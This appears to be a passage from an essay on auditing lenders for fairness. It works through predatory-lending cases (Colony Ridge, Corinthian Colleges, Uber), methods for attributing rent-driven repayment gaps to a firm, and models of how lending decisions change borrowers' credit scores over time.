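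The interest rate was one of several things that allegedly made the loans hard to repay. The company charged 10.9%, 11.9% or 12.9%, depending on the down payment and not on the buyer's credit. The agencies gave the example of a $45,000 loan over 20 years. The buyer would pay about $461 a month at 10.9%, compared with about $274 at 4.05%, the top of the range the agencies gave for standard 20-year mortgages. Loans on bare land usually cost more than ordinary mortgages, so not all of that difference is overcharging.

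Salespeople and advertisements said the lots came with water, sewer and power connections, but many did not, and some flooded. Buyers spent hundreds or thousands of dollars on connections while also making loan payments. The company began foreclosure within three years of purchase on at least 30% of the lots it had financed.

Most lenders lose money on a foreclosure, but according to the agencies, Colony Ridge took foreclosed lots back for the outstanding debt, kept any improvements the buyers had made, and sold the lots again, often at a higher price. The agencies counted 2,067 properties that the company had sold four or more times in less than four years.

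If Colony Ridge really accepted everyone, its approval rate was 100% for every group. In the invented town, the same policy would mean lending to all 1,000 renters and all 1,000 homeowners. The lender would satisfy demographic parity and equality of opportunity perfectly, but 500 renters would default instead of 100. It would violate only predictive parity, because 50% of renters would repay compared with 80% of homeowners, and an auditor might well interpret that gap as generosity toward renters. Tests of approval rates are designed to detect lenders that refuse too many people from one group, so they miss lenders that accept people who are bound to default.

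Targeting creates a second problem for these tests. They compare a lender's applicants with each other, so they leave out people who never applied because the lender did not advertise to them. If a lender sells a bad loan almost only to Hispanic buyers, the assessor has to compare its customers with other lenders' borrowers.

No court decided whether the allegations were true, and Colony Ridge denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 it agreed to a $68 million settlement, which the department described in *Civil Rights Division Secures $68M Settlement in Predatory Land Sales and Lending*. The company would spend $48 million on infrastructure and $20 million on law enforcement, and would start checking borrowers' income, assets and debts. Judge Alfred Bennett objected that the money would not compensate the borrowers. The parties then dropped their request for court supervision and ended the case.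 Orrick InfoBytes' *Court dismisses DOJ predatory lending and land sales case* (2026) reports that on April 28 Bennett dismissed the case with prejudice, so the same claims cannot be brought again, and declined to endorse the settlement.

### Another business that sets income or costs

Colony Ridge's land sales raised its borrowers' costs, but Corinthian Colleges is a more complete example of this channel. Corinthian was a for-profit chain with more than 100 campuses that depended on federal student aid. To keep receiving that aid, it had to get at least 10% of its revenue from other sources. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Aequitas Capital Management Inc* (2017), a complaint against an investment firm that funded Corinthian's student loans, describes how the chain allegedly met this requirement.

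Corinthian raised tuition above what federal aid would cover. In 2011 its chief executive gave colleagues a presentation that described "above market price increases to create 'funding gaps.'" Few students could fill the gap themselves, since more than 57% came from households with an income of $19,000 or less. Corinthian offered them its own private loans, called Genesis loans. The CFPB (2014) put the interest rate at about 15% in July 2011, plus a 6% fee, when the rate on federal student loans was about 3% to 7%. It also alleged that Corinthian inflated its job placement rates, partly by counting jobs that lasted a single day. Students thus borrowed in expectation of salaries that many were unlikely to earn, and more than 60% defaulted within three years.

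The loans were still worth making for Corinthian, even if students didn't repay them. Courthouse News quotes the CFPB's explanation that each dollar a student borrowed allowed the college to receive up to nine more in federal aid.

Approving more low-income students would have improved Corinthian's results on a test of approval rates, but it would also have put more people in default. The profit test would have been even more misleading, because the loans lost money and so would have counted as a discount to students, even though they existed only because the college had raised its prices.

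Corinthian went bankrupt and stopped defending itself against the CFPB's lawsuit, so the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois took the CFPB's allegations about Corinthian's conduct as true without testing them in its *Default Judgment and Order* (2015). The CFPB still had to support the amount of harm with evidence. The court accepted that 115,111 borrowers had been deceived into taking out loans and set the sum owed at $531 million. Corinthian had already dissolved and could not pay, as the CFPB (2015) acknowledged. The Education Department later canceled $5.8 billion in federal loans for 560,000 former students.

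Uber similarly controlled its borrowers' income. It set the fares, which largely determined what drivers earned, and arranged loans and leases for those who needed a car. In January 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Uber had misled drivers about both their earnings and the financing. According to the FTC, Uber advertised a median income of more than $90,000 a year in New York when the true figure was $61,000, and leases from $119 a week when the median payment was above $200. On average, drivers got worse rates than other people with similar credit scores.

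A driver who believed the advertisements might lease a car they could not afford on what the job paid. The two New York incomes differ by more than $550 a week, far more than the difference in lease payments. The false income claim could therefore have contributed more to defaults than the lease terms did, although an auditor who examined only the leases would not have seen it.

The FTC accused Uber of making misleading claims, not of cutting drivers' pay after they had borrowed. An assessor should still list that possibility, because a fare cut would immediately lower every driver's chance of repaying without changing anything in their loan applications.

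Uber had also promised financing regardless of credit history. If it kept that promise, a driver with bad credit whom other lenders had refused would count in its favor on a test of approval rates. Uber agreed to pay $20 million, and Digital Trends reported that it neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

### Past conduct that still affects applicants

The effects of a default can outlast the loan. In its complaint about the Genesis loans, the CFPB said that a default on a credit report can make it harder to rent an apartment, get a job or borrow on reasonable terms. If a former student later applied to the same firm for another loan, its model would count her default as evidence that she was a bad risk. The prediction might be accurate, but the firm's own tuition policy would have helped cause the default.

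Foreclosure also takes away savings. The Colony Ridge buyers who lost their lots allegedly lost whatever they had paid off and built there, leaving them less for another down payment. The settlement requires the company to plan how to repair the damage its reports did to defaulted borrowers' credit.

A lender's past conduct can even determine which group an applicant belongs to. A family that lost its house after a bank steered it into a subprime loan might apply today as renters. An audit comparing renters with homeowners would then treat the family's renter status as a given, even though it resulted from the bank's earlier conduct.

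This channel may be the easiest to overlook because the harmful act isn't part of the current loan program. But the firm can often check its old files to see how many of today's applicants once defaulted on its loans, paid its late fees or lost property to it.

### Where the list should stop

The narrowest defensible list would cover only the lender and its loans. The lender has good data on its loans and can change them, and an outside auditor can check the results. A wider list requires information from other businesses and eventually includes conduct that has little to do with credit. It also risks making every lender look guilty of harming its applicants.

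The narrow version is a problem because a company can decide which entities count as the lender. Banks formally issued the Genesis loans, and Corinthian bought them about two weeks later. Before a change in federal rules took effect in 2012, Corinthian arranged for the investment firm Aequitas to buy new loans instead, while promising to take back any that were more than 90 days late. An assessment confined to the official lender would have examined a bank that had no control over tuition.

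Colony Ridge also divided the work among companies. Some sold the land, another held the loans, and a separate business processed the loans for $100 per vacant lot. The CFPB and the Justice Department argued that the Colony Ridge companies were a single enterprise because they shared an executive, an office and staff. They also argued that all the companies, including the loan processor, were creditors under federal law, which covers businesses that regularly arrange credit or take part in credit decisions.

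A sensible list covers any company that owns the lender, belongs to it or shares its owner, as well as outside partners whose agreements shape the loans. For each, the assessor should include only conduct that changes what applicants earn, pay, owe or have on their credit records, and only if she can write down the steps by which it does so.

In the town, the parent company's rents belong on the list because its tenants pay them out of the same income they need for the loan, but its charitable donations do not. If a company's expansion pushes up the rents that other landlords charge, those increases also belong on the list, with a note that they depend on the landlords' decisions. A city's losses from foreclosures, however serious, do not belong because the city is not an applicant.

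Aequitas would be inside the boundary. The CFPB alleged that Aequitas knew why Corinthian had raised tuition, and that it got the college to agree not to endorse any other tuition loans. Someone who only invested in Aequitas would be outside the boundary because they had no influence over the loans.

Using a legal definition of whose conduct counts as the lender's would be simpler, but it might leave out the conduct that matters most. According to the agencies' complaint in the Colony Ridge case, federal consumer finance law covers a lender's parent or sister company if that company also provides a service connected with the lending. A parent that only collects rent would seem to fall outside that definition, even if its rent increases were the main reason tenants defaulted.

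There is good reason to include doubtful items at this stage. The assessor can remove a harmless item after estimating its effect, but she will never estimate the effect of something she left out. A longer list means more work, and a firm that wanted to delay the assessment could pad it with trivial items. Requiring a written causal chain from each act to the applicant's finances limits this, since most trivial items won't have one.

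### Signs that something is missing

The most telling sign is that a firm gains when its loans fail. Colony Ridge could resell the land, and Corinthian could collect federal aid. In the town, the gain might be less obvious. If renters borrow to pay their rent, the parent company receives the rent whether or not they repay the lender. The lender's accounts would show a loss on each default, but the group's combined accounts might show a gain. An assessor who finds a company tolerating heavy loan losses should ask what else the loans bring in.

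A company that expects and accepts defaults also warrants a closer look. In December 2012, Aequitas predicted that 57% of the loans under its new agreement would fail, but still recommended buying them. According to the CFPB, an Aequitas employee had asked, "with defaults this high, how can we defend our practices?"

Prices can also reveal a channel. Colony Ridge's interest rates did not depend on a borrower's credit, and Uber's drivers paid more than people with similar credit scores paid elsewhere. When risk does not explain the price, borrowers may have no other option or may not know they have one. A lender that ignores applicants' incomes is also suspect, because a lender that needed repayment would consider them.

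The simplest check is to count how many applicants already deal with the firm in another role. Every Genesis borrower was a Corinthian student, and Uber's program was for its own drivers. If 900 of the town's 1,000 renters were tenants of the lender's parent company, an assessment that left out rents would omit the most obvious possible source of harm.

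## Estimating how much of the disadvantage the firm caused

Once the parent company's rents are on the list, the assessor has to estimate how many renters could have repaid a loan if the company had not raised their rents. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because the increases happened, so she has to infer it from people whose rents did not go up.

### From rent to refusal

Suppose one of the town's renters takes home $3,000 a month. She pays $1,500 in rent and $1,250 for food, transport and other necessities, which leaves $250. A $1,000 loan at the lender's 31% costs her about $109 a month for a year, so she can afford it. Then the parent company raises her rent by 10%, which leaves her with $100, and she can no longer afford the loan. If she also misses a card payment, her score drops and the lender turns her down.

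The firm's conduct therefore raises the rent, which leaves tenants with less money to repay their loans, and their repayment then affects the score and the decision. A neighbor with $400 to spare would lose the same $150 and still be able to repay. The damage depends on how many tenants already had little to spare, so the same rent increase in a richer town might cause hardly any defaults.

"Acted otherwise" also needs a definition. The running example assumes that the company left rents alone and that 700 renters would then repay. If its maintenance costs had gone up, a smaller rent increase might be the fairer comparison, and the figure might be 650. The assessor should choose the alternative before she sees any results, or the firm will propose whichever one makes it look best.

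### Why tracing the effect of race starts too late

Fairness researchers already use causal diagrams, in which arrows connect each factor to the things it affects. The diagrams usually start with the applicant's race or sex and follow its influence through education and income to the decision. In the town, a researcher using this method would ask whether the lender would have approved a renter had she been a homeowner. The researcher would imagine her with different savings and a mortgage but leave the parent company's rent policy unchanged, because the diagram starts after the company's conduct.

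Tang, London and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, make a general version of this criticism in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2026, first released in 2025). They want researchers to measure social determinants, which are conditions of a place or institution that shape people's lives, such as school funding or pollution. A social determinant must describe a context that many people share, and social forces must substantially shape how it varies. If it is an average over a group of people, the group's boundaries must not depend on its members' characteristics. The average rent in a zip code would qualify, but the zip code itself would not, because it is only a label for an area and nobody can improve it.

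Much of the field's data omits such factors. Tang and colleagues point out that the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark for fairness methods, contains no addresses, and that well-known causal methods leave them out too. Those methods also tend to assume that what happens to one person does not affect another. Housing markets violate that assumption because a well-paid newcomer's bid can raise their neighbors' rent.

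The existing methods can include rent in the diagram as something that race influences and that in turn influences repayment. Tang and colleagues object that this treats rent as a fixed consequence of race, when people could change it directly. They are right about how the methods are usually applied, but the mathematics does not require it. An assessor can draw a diagram that starts with the company's rent policy. Tang and colleagues recommend something similar when they ask for causal models that treat social conditions as targets for intervention.

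Measuring a condition does not show who caused it. In Californian census data, Tang and colleagues found that Black women's median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Some of that difference must come from people with higher incomes choosing better areas. Tang and colleagues also propose a metric, Social Determinant Parity, that would compare outcomes between areas instead of between races. In the town, it could show that renters get fewer loans in the districts where rents rose most, but not whether the parent company, another landlord or the council caused the increases.

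### Two-thirds of the gap

The rent increases widened the gap between the groups' repayment rates from 10 percentage points to 30, so the firm's share is

1 − (gap without the conduct ÷ gap with the conduct) = 1 − (10 ÷ 30) = 2/3

This estimate assumes that the firm had no effect on homeowners. It might have helped them by raising the value of their houses, or hurt them by making local services more expensive. The table gives the firm's share of the gap under different assumptions about how many people in each group would have repaid without its conduct.

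| | 650 renters | 700 renters | 750 renters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 homeowners (the firm helped 40) | 63% | 80% | 97% |
| 800 homeowners (no effect) | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 840 homeowners (the firm hurt 40) | 37% | 53% | 70% |

An error of 50 renters, or 5% of the group, changes the share by about 17 percentage points, and an error of 40 homeowners changes it by about 13.

The bottom row has the lowest shares even though the firm does the most damage there. If the firm leaves 40 homeowners unable to repay as well as 200 renters, the gap between the groups shrinks, and so does the firm's share of it. A firm could therefore reduce its share by harming homeowners too, just as it could improve its fairness metrics by making them poorer. The number of renters affected is a safer figure because it does not depend on what happened to homeowners.

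The share attributed to the firm also depends on the denominator. Of the 500 renters who would not repay, 300 would have been unable to repay anyway, so the rent increases account for 40% of the renters who cannot repay but 67% of the gap. The firm will probably quote the first figure and its critics the second. Both are correct, so the assessor should publish both, along with the number of people they represent.

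### Comparing places before and after

The most common way to estimate the 700 is to compare an affected place with an unaffected one, before and after the change. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

Suppose 72% of the town's renters could have repaid such a loan before the increases, compared with 50% now. In a similar town nearby, where the parent company owns nothing, the figure fell from 74% to 72% over the same period. The second town's 2-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the effect of the increases is

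(50 − 72) − (72 − 74) = −20 percentage points

Without the increases, then, 70% of the town's renters would have been able to repay.

The estimate depends on the assumption that both towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount. If a factory closed in the first town that year, the method would wrongly attribute the effects of the layoffs to the landlord. The assessor can check whether the two towns changed by similar amounts in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but not proven.

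The company may also have harmed the comparison town, in which case the comparison understates the harm it caused. In Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026), a housing analyst describes how people who cannot afford to buy in California move to Texas and push up prices there. If tenants priced out of the first town caused the whole 2-point fall in the second, the true effect is 22 points, and 720 renters would have repaid.

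Departures can also distort the result. When the poorest tenants leave, average tenant finances may improve even though everyone is worse off. A sound study therefore follows people to their new addresses. It also needs credit records from outside the lender, since the lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A natural experiment, in which an event unrelated to the residents' finances decides who is affected, can give a cleaner comparison. Pennington (2021) used building fires in San Francisco, which free up sites in places developers did not choose, and found that rents and displacement fell near new market-rate housing. Asquith, Mast and Reed (2020), in *Supply Shock Versus Demand Shock*, compared homes near new apartment buildings with homes slightly farther away or near sites that developers built on later. They found that the new buildings lowered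 nearby rents by 5 to 7%. Neither study is about a lender, but an assessor could use the same designs if, for example, the parent company had bought some apartment blocks and narrowly lost the bidding for others.

### When a high-paying employer arrives

The parent company in the town raises its own tenants' rents, while the Tech Giant in Kasirzadeh's story harms residents indirectly, by bringing in well-paid workers who compete for housing. The best evidence on this indirect effect comes from *The Effects of High-skilled Firm Entry on Incumbent Residents* (Qian and Tan, 2021). Qian and Tan studied 391 cases between 1990 and 2010 in which a large employer of mostly college-educated workers opened a new site in the United States, and tracked existing nearby residents for 13 years.

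Companies do not choose sites at random, and they may prefer neighborhoods where rents would have risen without them. According to Kenan Institute's *The Role of High-Tech Firms in Driving Gentrification*, Qian and Tan accounted for this by modeling how high-tech companies choose sites, including the role of local rents, demographics and distance to other firms. They then compared people near the chosen sites, each of which came with a promise of at least 500 jobs, with people in similar neighborhoods of the same county where a company might have built but did not. The data covered the moves, homes and credit histories of about 45 million residents.

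College-educated residents gained the most, especially those who owned their homes. Homeowners without degrees gained less, and renters without degrees were worse off because their rents rose while their wages changed little. Qian and Tan used a model of how people choose where to live and work to combine the changes in wages, rents and local amenities into one measure of welfare. By that measure, renters without degrees lost the equivalent of 0.2% of their earlier wages each year.

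For someone earning $40,000, that is $80 a year. The Kenan Institute gives a larger figure of $448 a year for renters without degrees who live within a ten-minute commute. But that is their loss relative to college-educated homeowners, who gained, not the amount missing from the renters' budgets.

These losses are far smaller than the ones in Mandy's story. One ordinary employer probably does not cause many reliable borrowers to default. But the study covered only places that gained a single such firm within five years. Qian said the effects could be much greater where several firms cluster or where a large one enters a small or depressed area. The average also doesn't show that renters who had to leave tended to end up in poorer neighborhoods with worse prospects for their children.

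Five to eight years after a firm arrived, college-educated homeowners nearby had less debt and fewer late payments than similar people farther away. If the town's homeowners benefited similarly, the row with 760 homeowners in the table above applies, and the firm's share of the gap is 80%, not 67%. But the gains may not reach every owner. Fortune (2026) reported that home prices in the cheapest Bay Area zip codes had fallen over two years while AI wealth pushed up prices elsewhere.

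Other research does not fully agree about who loses. Zhao (2024) studied neighborhoods where a local technology company went public. Wages rose for both high-skilled and less skilled workers, but only the less skilled were displaced, and homelessness increased. The economist Robert French writes that interpretations of how gentrification affects existing residents differ, partly because some studies find that it has little effect on whether they move.

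### San Francisco and the AI companies

San Francisco in 2026 looks like the kind of cluster Qian had in mind. Mayor Daniel Lurie declared a "rent emergency" on September 10 (Gilman, 2026, *Lurie declares ‘rent emergency’ as S.F. rents spike due to AI boom*). By October, an average one-bedroom apartment cost $4,400 a month, more than 25% higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *美国AI热潮，让老百姓租不起房子了* (2026). About two-thirds of the city's residents rent.

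Sources disagree even about how much San Francisco rents have risen. Insurance Journal's *San Francisco Rents Spike 22% in a Year* (2026) put the yearly rise at 22%, while Bisnow's *While U.S. Apartment Rents Stall, San Francisco Market Accelerates* reported 8.4%, using figures from the listing site Apartments.com. An assessor's choice between these sources would change the estimated harm by a factor of more than two before she had attributed any of it to anyone.

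Listing sites track the rents landlords ask of new tenants. San Francisco limits increases for many existing tenants, so a 25% rise in asking rents does not mean that current residents pay 25% more. Their greater risk may be losing their apartments. Xinhua reported that eviction notices had risen 44% from the previous year and that some landlords were looking for loopholes to remove long-term tenants.

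Officials now blame AI for much of the increase in rents. *Status of the San Francisco Economy* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2026) cites a 14% rise in asking rents from March to July as the clearest evidence that the AI investment boom is driving growth. In *AI's Role in San Francisco's Economic Recovery*, the city's chief economist, Egan (2026), attributes the spike to fast-growing demand and "chronic supply rigidities". Fifteen months earlier, when a large landlord told investors that AI was a big part of the rise, The Real Deal (2025) reported that Egan was not so sure, and noted how far rents had fallen before. The effects of a rebound from the pandemic can be hard to distinguish from those of an AI boom at first.

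None of these sources estimates what rents would have been without the AI companies, and no published study appears to do so. Such an estimate is difficult to make from the simple comparisons available. Fortune (2025) reported that rents had risen 6% across the city and 13% in Mission Bay, near OpenAI's headquarters. The 7-point difference is not a reliable measure of OpenAI's effect, because its employees live all over the city and may have caused some of the 6% rise, and because rents in an area full of new apartments might have risen faster anyway.

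A comparison with another technology hub has the opposite problem. CoStar News (2026) reported that rents rose 6.3% over the year in San Francisco and fell 4.8% in Austin, Texas. Developers had built so many apartments in Austin that landlords had to cut rents, so the 11-point gap reflects construction as much as AI.

### From higher rent to missed payments

Evidence that higher rents cause people to default on other loans is harder to find than evidence about the rents themselves. Qian and Tan's finding on late payments is about homeowners whose finances improved, so although it is consistent with the causal chain, it does not show how many renters default when their rent goes up.

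The town's lender could estimate the effect of rent increases by comparing tenants whose leases renew at different times. Suppose the parent company raises each tenant's rent at renewal. Tenants whose leases end in January then pay the higher rent for eleven months longer than those whose leases end in December, and the month someone moved in has little to do with how reliable they are. If 20% of the January tenants had missed a loan payment by November, compared with 12% of the December tenants, the increase would have raised the share who missed a payment by about 8 percentage points. This might be an underestimate, since tenants who expect an increase may start to cut back early.

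Without such data, the assessor could use household budgets to count the tenants whose spare income falls below the loan payment when the rent goes up. That would probably overestimate the damage, because some people take extra shifts or find a roommate. Using both methods would at least give her a low figure and a high one.

### More than one cause

So far the calculation has removed one company's conduct and left everything else in place. This method fails when another firm would have done the same damage. Suppose a utility company also raised its charges, and either increase alone would have left the same 200 renters unable to repay. Without the rent increase, the 200 still could not repay because of the utility bill, and the reverse is also true. Each firm could truthfully claim that its own conduct made no difference, although together they left 200 people unable to repay.

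The assessor should first estimate what would have happened if neither firm had raised its prices, which puts their combined effect at 200. To divide that number, she could use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. She would add the causes one at a time in every possible order and average what each one adds. Whichever comes first, the rent increase or the utility increase, adds 200 and the other adds nothing, so each firm's average is 100.

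The Shapley value also assigns 100 renters to each firm when neither increase would have been enough by itself to cause the harm. In that case, removing either increase would save all 200 renters, so the ordinary counterfactual assigns 200 to each firm, or 400 in total. The Shapley shares add up to the correct total of 200, but they are the same whether each firm could have prevented all of the harm on its own or none of it. A report should therefore give the ordinary counterfactual figure alongside the Shapley value.

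With many small contributors, each firm's effect may be too small to measure. CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market* (2026) counts 413 AI companies in the city, up from 23 in 2022. No study could detect what the departure of one typical startup would do to rents. The assessor can only estimate the combined effect and divide it among the firms in proportion to something connected to the cause, such as how many highly paid staff each employs. If the AI companies together had raised rents by 10%, and one of them employed an eighth of their highly paid staff, its share would be 1.25%, or about $50 a month on a $4,000 apartment, which matters to the renter with $250 to spare.

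Sometimes firms that each contribute little to a disadvantage act together. Many landlords set rents with the same pricing software, and *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) cites an estimate that average rents are about 4% higher where every landlord uses it. Studying each landlord separately would miss most of that effect, because it comes from all of them following the same recommendations.

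*Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) distinguishes the fairness of one firm's decisions from the fairness of the combined outcome of all firms' decisions. Suppose a second lender opens in the town and also approves 80% of reliable applicants in each group. If the two lenders make unrelated mistakes about homeowners, 96% of reliable homeowners, or 768 of 800, will get at least one approval. If both rely on the same incomplete records for renters, they may both refuse the same 100 reliable renters, so that only 80% of reliable renters get an approval. Each lender would then satisfy equality of opportunity, but across the town the share of reliable applicants with at least one approval would be 16 percentage points higher for homeowners than for renters.

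Ray and colleagues define the wider system broadly enough to include anyone whose actions affect lending or repayment, so a landlord would count. But their simulation contains only borrowers and lenders. An assessor applying the idea to the town would have to add the parent company and compare the system's outcomes at the old and new rents.

### Planning rules and jobs

Companies accused of driving up rents often blame government restrictions on housing, and they may be partly right. Axios' *AI hiring spree pushes San Francisco rents to pre-pandemic levels* (2025) attributes rising rents partly to decades of stalled housing growth, and the Controller's Office found no lasting increase in building permits as rents climbed in 2026. Well-meant rules can also raise rents. After San Francisco voters extended rent control in 1994, some landlords converted or redeveloped their buildings. Diamond,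 McQuade and Qian (2020), in *Rent Control Effects*, estimate that the resulting loss of rental housing raised market rents by 5.1%.

Suppose that with looser planning rules, the town's renters could have moved somewhere cheaper, and the parent company's rent increases would have left only 50 of them unable to repay instead of 200. The company could say that the rules caused 150 of the cases. But under the same rules, none of the 200 would have lost the ability to repay if the company had not raised rents. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because 150 of the cases required both the rules and the rent increases. It makes sense to hold the rules fixed when assessing the company, since it knew about them when it set the rents. If the company lobbied for the rules, however, they count as part of its conduct.

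Benefits are also difficult to count, because a homeowner's gain does not help a renter make a loan payment. Mission Local (2026) reports that the San Francisco controller's office has repeatedly called rent growth a "bright spot" for the city's economy. Qian and Tan's representative firm, with 1,000 new employees in a metropolitan area of 1.1 million, produced gains worth $25 million a year across all residents. These benefits are real, but an estimate of the renters' disadvantage should count only those that reach renters.

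Suppose the parent company employs 40 of the town's renters, who could not repay a loan without those jobs. If the company had never existed, 660 renters would have repaid rather than 700, and its share of the gap would be 53%. The right figure is still 700, though the company would prefer 660, because as a landlord it could have kept the jobs without raising rents. The Tech Giant has a better case for counting its jobs, because its well-paid employees drove up rents. It could not have hired them without some increase in rents, though it might have built housing for them.

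### What range to report

An assessor should give a central estimate, a range for statistical error and a separate range for the assumptions that the data cannot settle. If the comparison with the neighboring town is accurate to within 5 percentage points, the rent increases left about 200 renters in the town unable to repay, within a range of 150 to 250. If homeowners were unaffected, the increases caused between 50% and 83% of the gap. If the increases could also have raised or lowered the number of homeowners unable to repay by up to 40, the range widens to between 37% and 97%.

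The wider range is less impressive than "two-thirds", but even at its low end, the parent company caused more than a third of the gap and left 150 people unable to repay. The assessor should say what would overturn her main finding. For instance, assuming homeowners were unaffected, the company caused less than half of the gap only if fewer than 650 renters would have repaid without the company's actions.

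The San Francisco evidence does not support a range of this kind for any one company. Mission Local wrote that it was unclear how much of the rent increase was directly attributable to the AI industry, let alone to one company. An assessor of a lender owned by one of those companies should report the size of the increase, the other likely causes, and a range for the company's share that starts near zero. She should leave out a central estimate until a study can support one.

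## Projecting how loans change borrowers' position over time

The rent increases left 200 renters unable to repay, but that figure covers only one round of loans. Borrowers who repay on time build better credit records, while those who default end up with worse records and may still owe the money. When they apply again, the lender's model scores them partly on the results of its earlier decisions. A gap between two groups can therefore grow even if the lender treats reliable applicants in both groups alike.

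To project that growth, an assessor needs a model of how being granted or refused a loan affects an applicant.

### Thresholds and average scores

Most later work starts from the model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018). The model represents each group by its score distribution, the share of its members at each credit score. The lender sets a threshold for each group and approves everyone above it. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score, defaulting lowers it, and being refused leaves it unchanged.

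If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, a loan changes that person's score on average by

Δ(x) = gain × ρ(x) − loss × (1 − ρ(x))

The change in the group's mean score is then

Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores, π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the share of those people the lender approves.

In their main test, the researchers set the gain from repayment at 75 points and the loss from default at 150. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Someone with an 80% chance gains 30 points on average, and someone with a 50% chance loses 37.5. So as a lender lowers its threshold, the group's mean score first rises, then falls as riskier people borrow, and can end up lower than if the lender had made no loans.

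The lender also has a break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it should lend to anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If a default costs ten times as much, the minimum is 91%. Both are higher than the borrowers' break-even point of two-thirds, so a lender that cared only about profit would stop before its loans began to hurt borrowers on average. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender never lowers a group's mean score if its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'.

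That condition fits a bank that loses most of the principal on a default and otherwise earns only modest interest, but not a firm that gains when its loans fail, as Colony Ridge allegedly did. The condition can also fail when interest is high. A lender whose interest equals the sum lent breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, well below the level under which the average borrower loses.

A fairness metric can also push a lender past the borrowers' break-even point. Under demographic parity, the approval rate that suits the better-off group may be too high for the other. Equality of opportunity can cause the same problem, though the researchers found conditions under which only demographic parity causes harm. Equality of opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If a profit-seeking lender already approves a larger share of reliable applicants in that group than in the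 other, it may equalize the shares by approving fewer of them.

### A test on American credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which ranged from 300 to 850. The data showed how scores were distributed among Black and white Americans, and how often people at each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next 18 to 24 months. The researchers then simulated a lender that maximized profit, either without constraints or subject to one of two fairness metrics.

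Demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' mean score when a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit. The heavier losses made the bank more cautious with everyone, which lowered the shared approval rate enough for Black borrowers' mean score to rise. Equality of opportunity never lowered their mean score, and at the four-to-one ratio it raised it about as much as unconstrained profit-seeking did.

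The scores and repayment rates came from the data, but the researchers chose the 75-point gain for repayment and the 150-point penalty for default. The larger the penalty, the worse demographic parity looks. The test shows that enforcing a fairness metric can lower the scores of the group it is meant to protect, but it doesn't show that any real bank has done this.

The model also assumes that the bank reads scores correctly. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness, fairness metrics are more likely to help, because the bank was lending that group too little. Audits by Coots and colleagues and by Elzayn and colleagues found the opposite error. A lender that overestimates the group's creditworthiness is already closer to lending it too much.

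Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank raises the disadvantaged group's mean score as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost profit. This avoids loans that are likely to hurt the borrower, but it relies even more on knowing how a loan changes a borrower's score.

### The town's scores after one round

The same point values give the following results for the town's lender.

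| | Homeowners | Renters, rents raised | Renters, rents left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repay | 640 | 400 | 560 |
| Points gained, at 75 each | 48,000 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| Borrowers who default | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Points lost, at 150 each | 6,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Net points | 42,000 | 15,000 | 33,000 |
| Change per applicant | +42 | +15 | +33 |

Homeowners gain 42 points on average and renters gain 15, so the gap between their mean scores widens by 27 points. Equality of opportunity holds throughout. If the parent company had left rents alone, renters would have gained 33 points and the gap would have widened by only 9.

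The rent increases therefore account for 18 of the 27 points. They prevent 160 renters from getting a loan they would have repaid, which lowers the average by 12 points, and they add 40 defaults, which lowers it by another 6.

Eighteen is two-thirds of 27, and the rents also caused two-thirds of the gap in repayment rates. The two shares match because the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. If r is a group's repayment rate, its change per applicant is

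0.8 × 75 × r − 0.2 × 150 × (1 − r) = 90r − 30

The gap in scores therefore widens by 90 times the difference in repayment rates, which is 27 points when the rates differ by 30 percentage points and 9 points when they differ by 10. The projection shows that the disadvantage grows with each round of loans even though the lender keeps passing the test, but it gives the assessor no new evidence about the lender's share of the blame.

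The result about demographic parity also holds in the town. To satisfy it, the lender would have to approve 180 more renters, of whom 36 would repay and 144 would default. Together they would lose a net 18,900 points, which would turn the renters' average gain of 15 points into a loss of about 4.

A second round shows the feedback. Suppose that a group's repayment rate rises by one percentage point for every 10-point increase in its mean score. Homeowners would then start the second round with a repayment rate of 84.2% and renters with 51.5%, and the gap in scores would widen by another 29 points instead of 27. If rents did not change, the gap would widen by about 10 points in the second round.

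Liu and colleagues project only one round of lending. They note that over longer periods "economic background variables might dominate the effect of selection", which is a sensible reason for caution about long forecasts. In the town, however, the lender's parent company sets one of those variables, the rent.

### When refused applicants give up

In the models described so far, everyone applies again. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulator in which people may stop applying. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics drawn from the Adult dataset, and the men start out wealthier. Members of a group apply more often when the group is wealthy and when the lender has recently approved other members, so a group that the lender keeps refusing applies less.

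The lender in the simulator is a program that learns by trial and error. The researchers trained versions of it to pursue different goals, then ran each for 3,000 episodes of 200 decisions. The most successful versions took account of how their decisions would affect later applications. Among these, the version trained only for profit finished with a gap of about 1,181 units between men's and women's average wealth. Adding a penalty for any departure from equality of opportunity reduced the gap only slightly, to 1,087. A third version, penalized for the wealth gap itself, reduced it to 46.5 while earning about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

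The second version met its target early, after which the penalty had no effect. But men went on to file four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at 5 to 7%, then fell to 1.8% as fewer and fewer women applied, even though the lender was treating reliable applicants equally.

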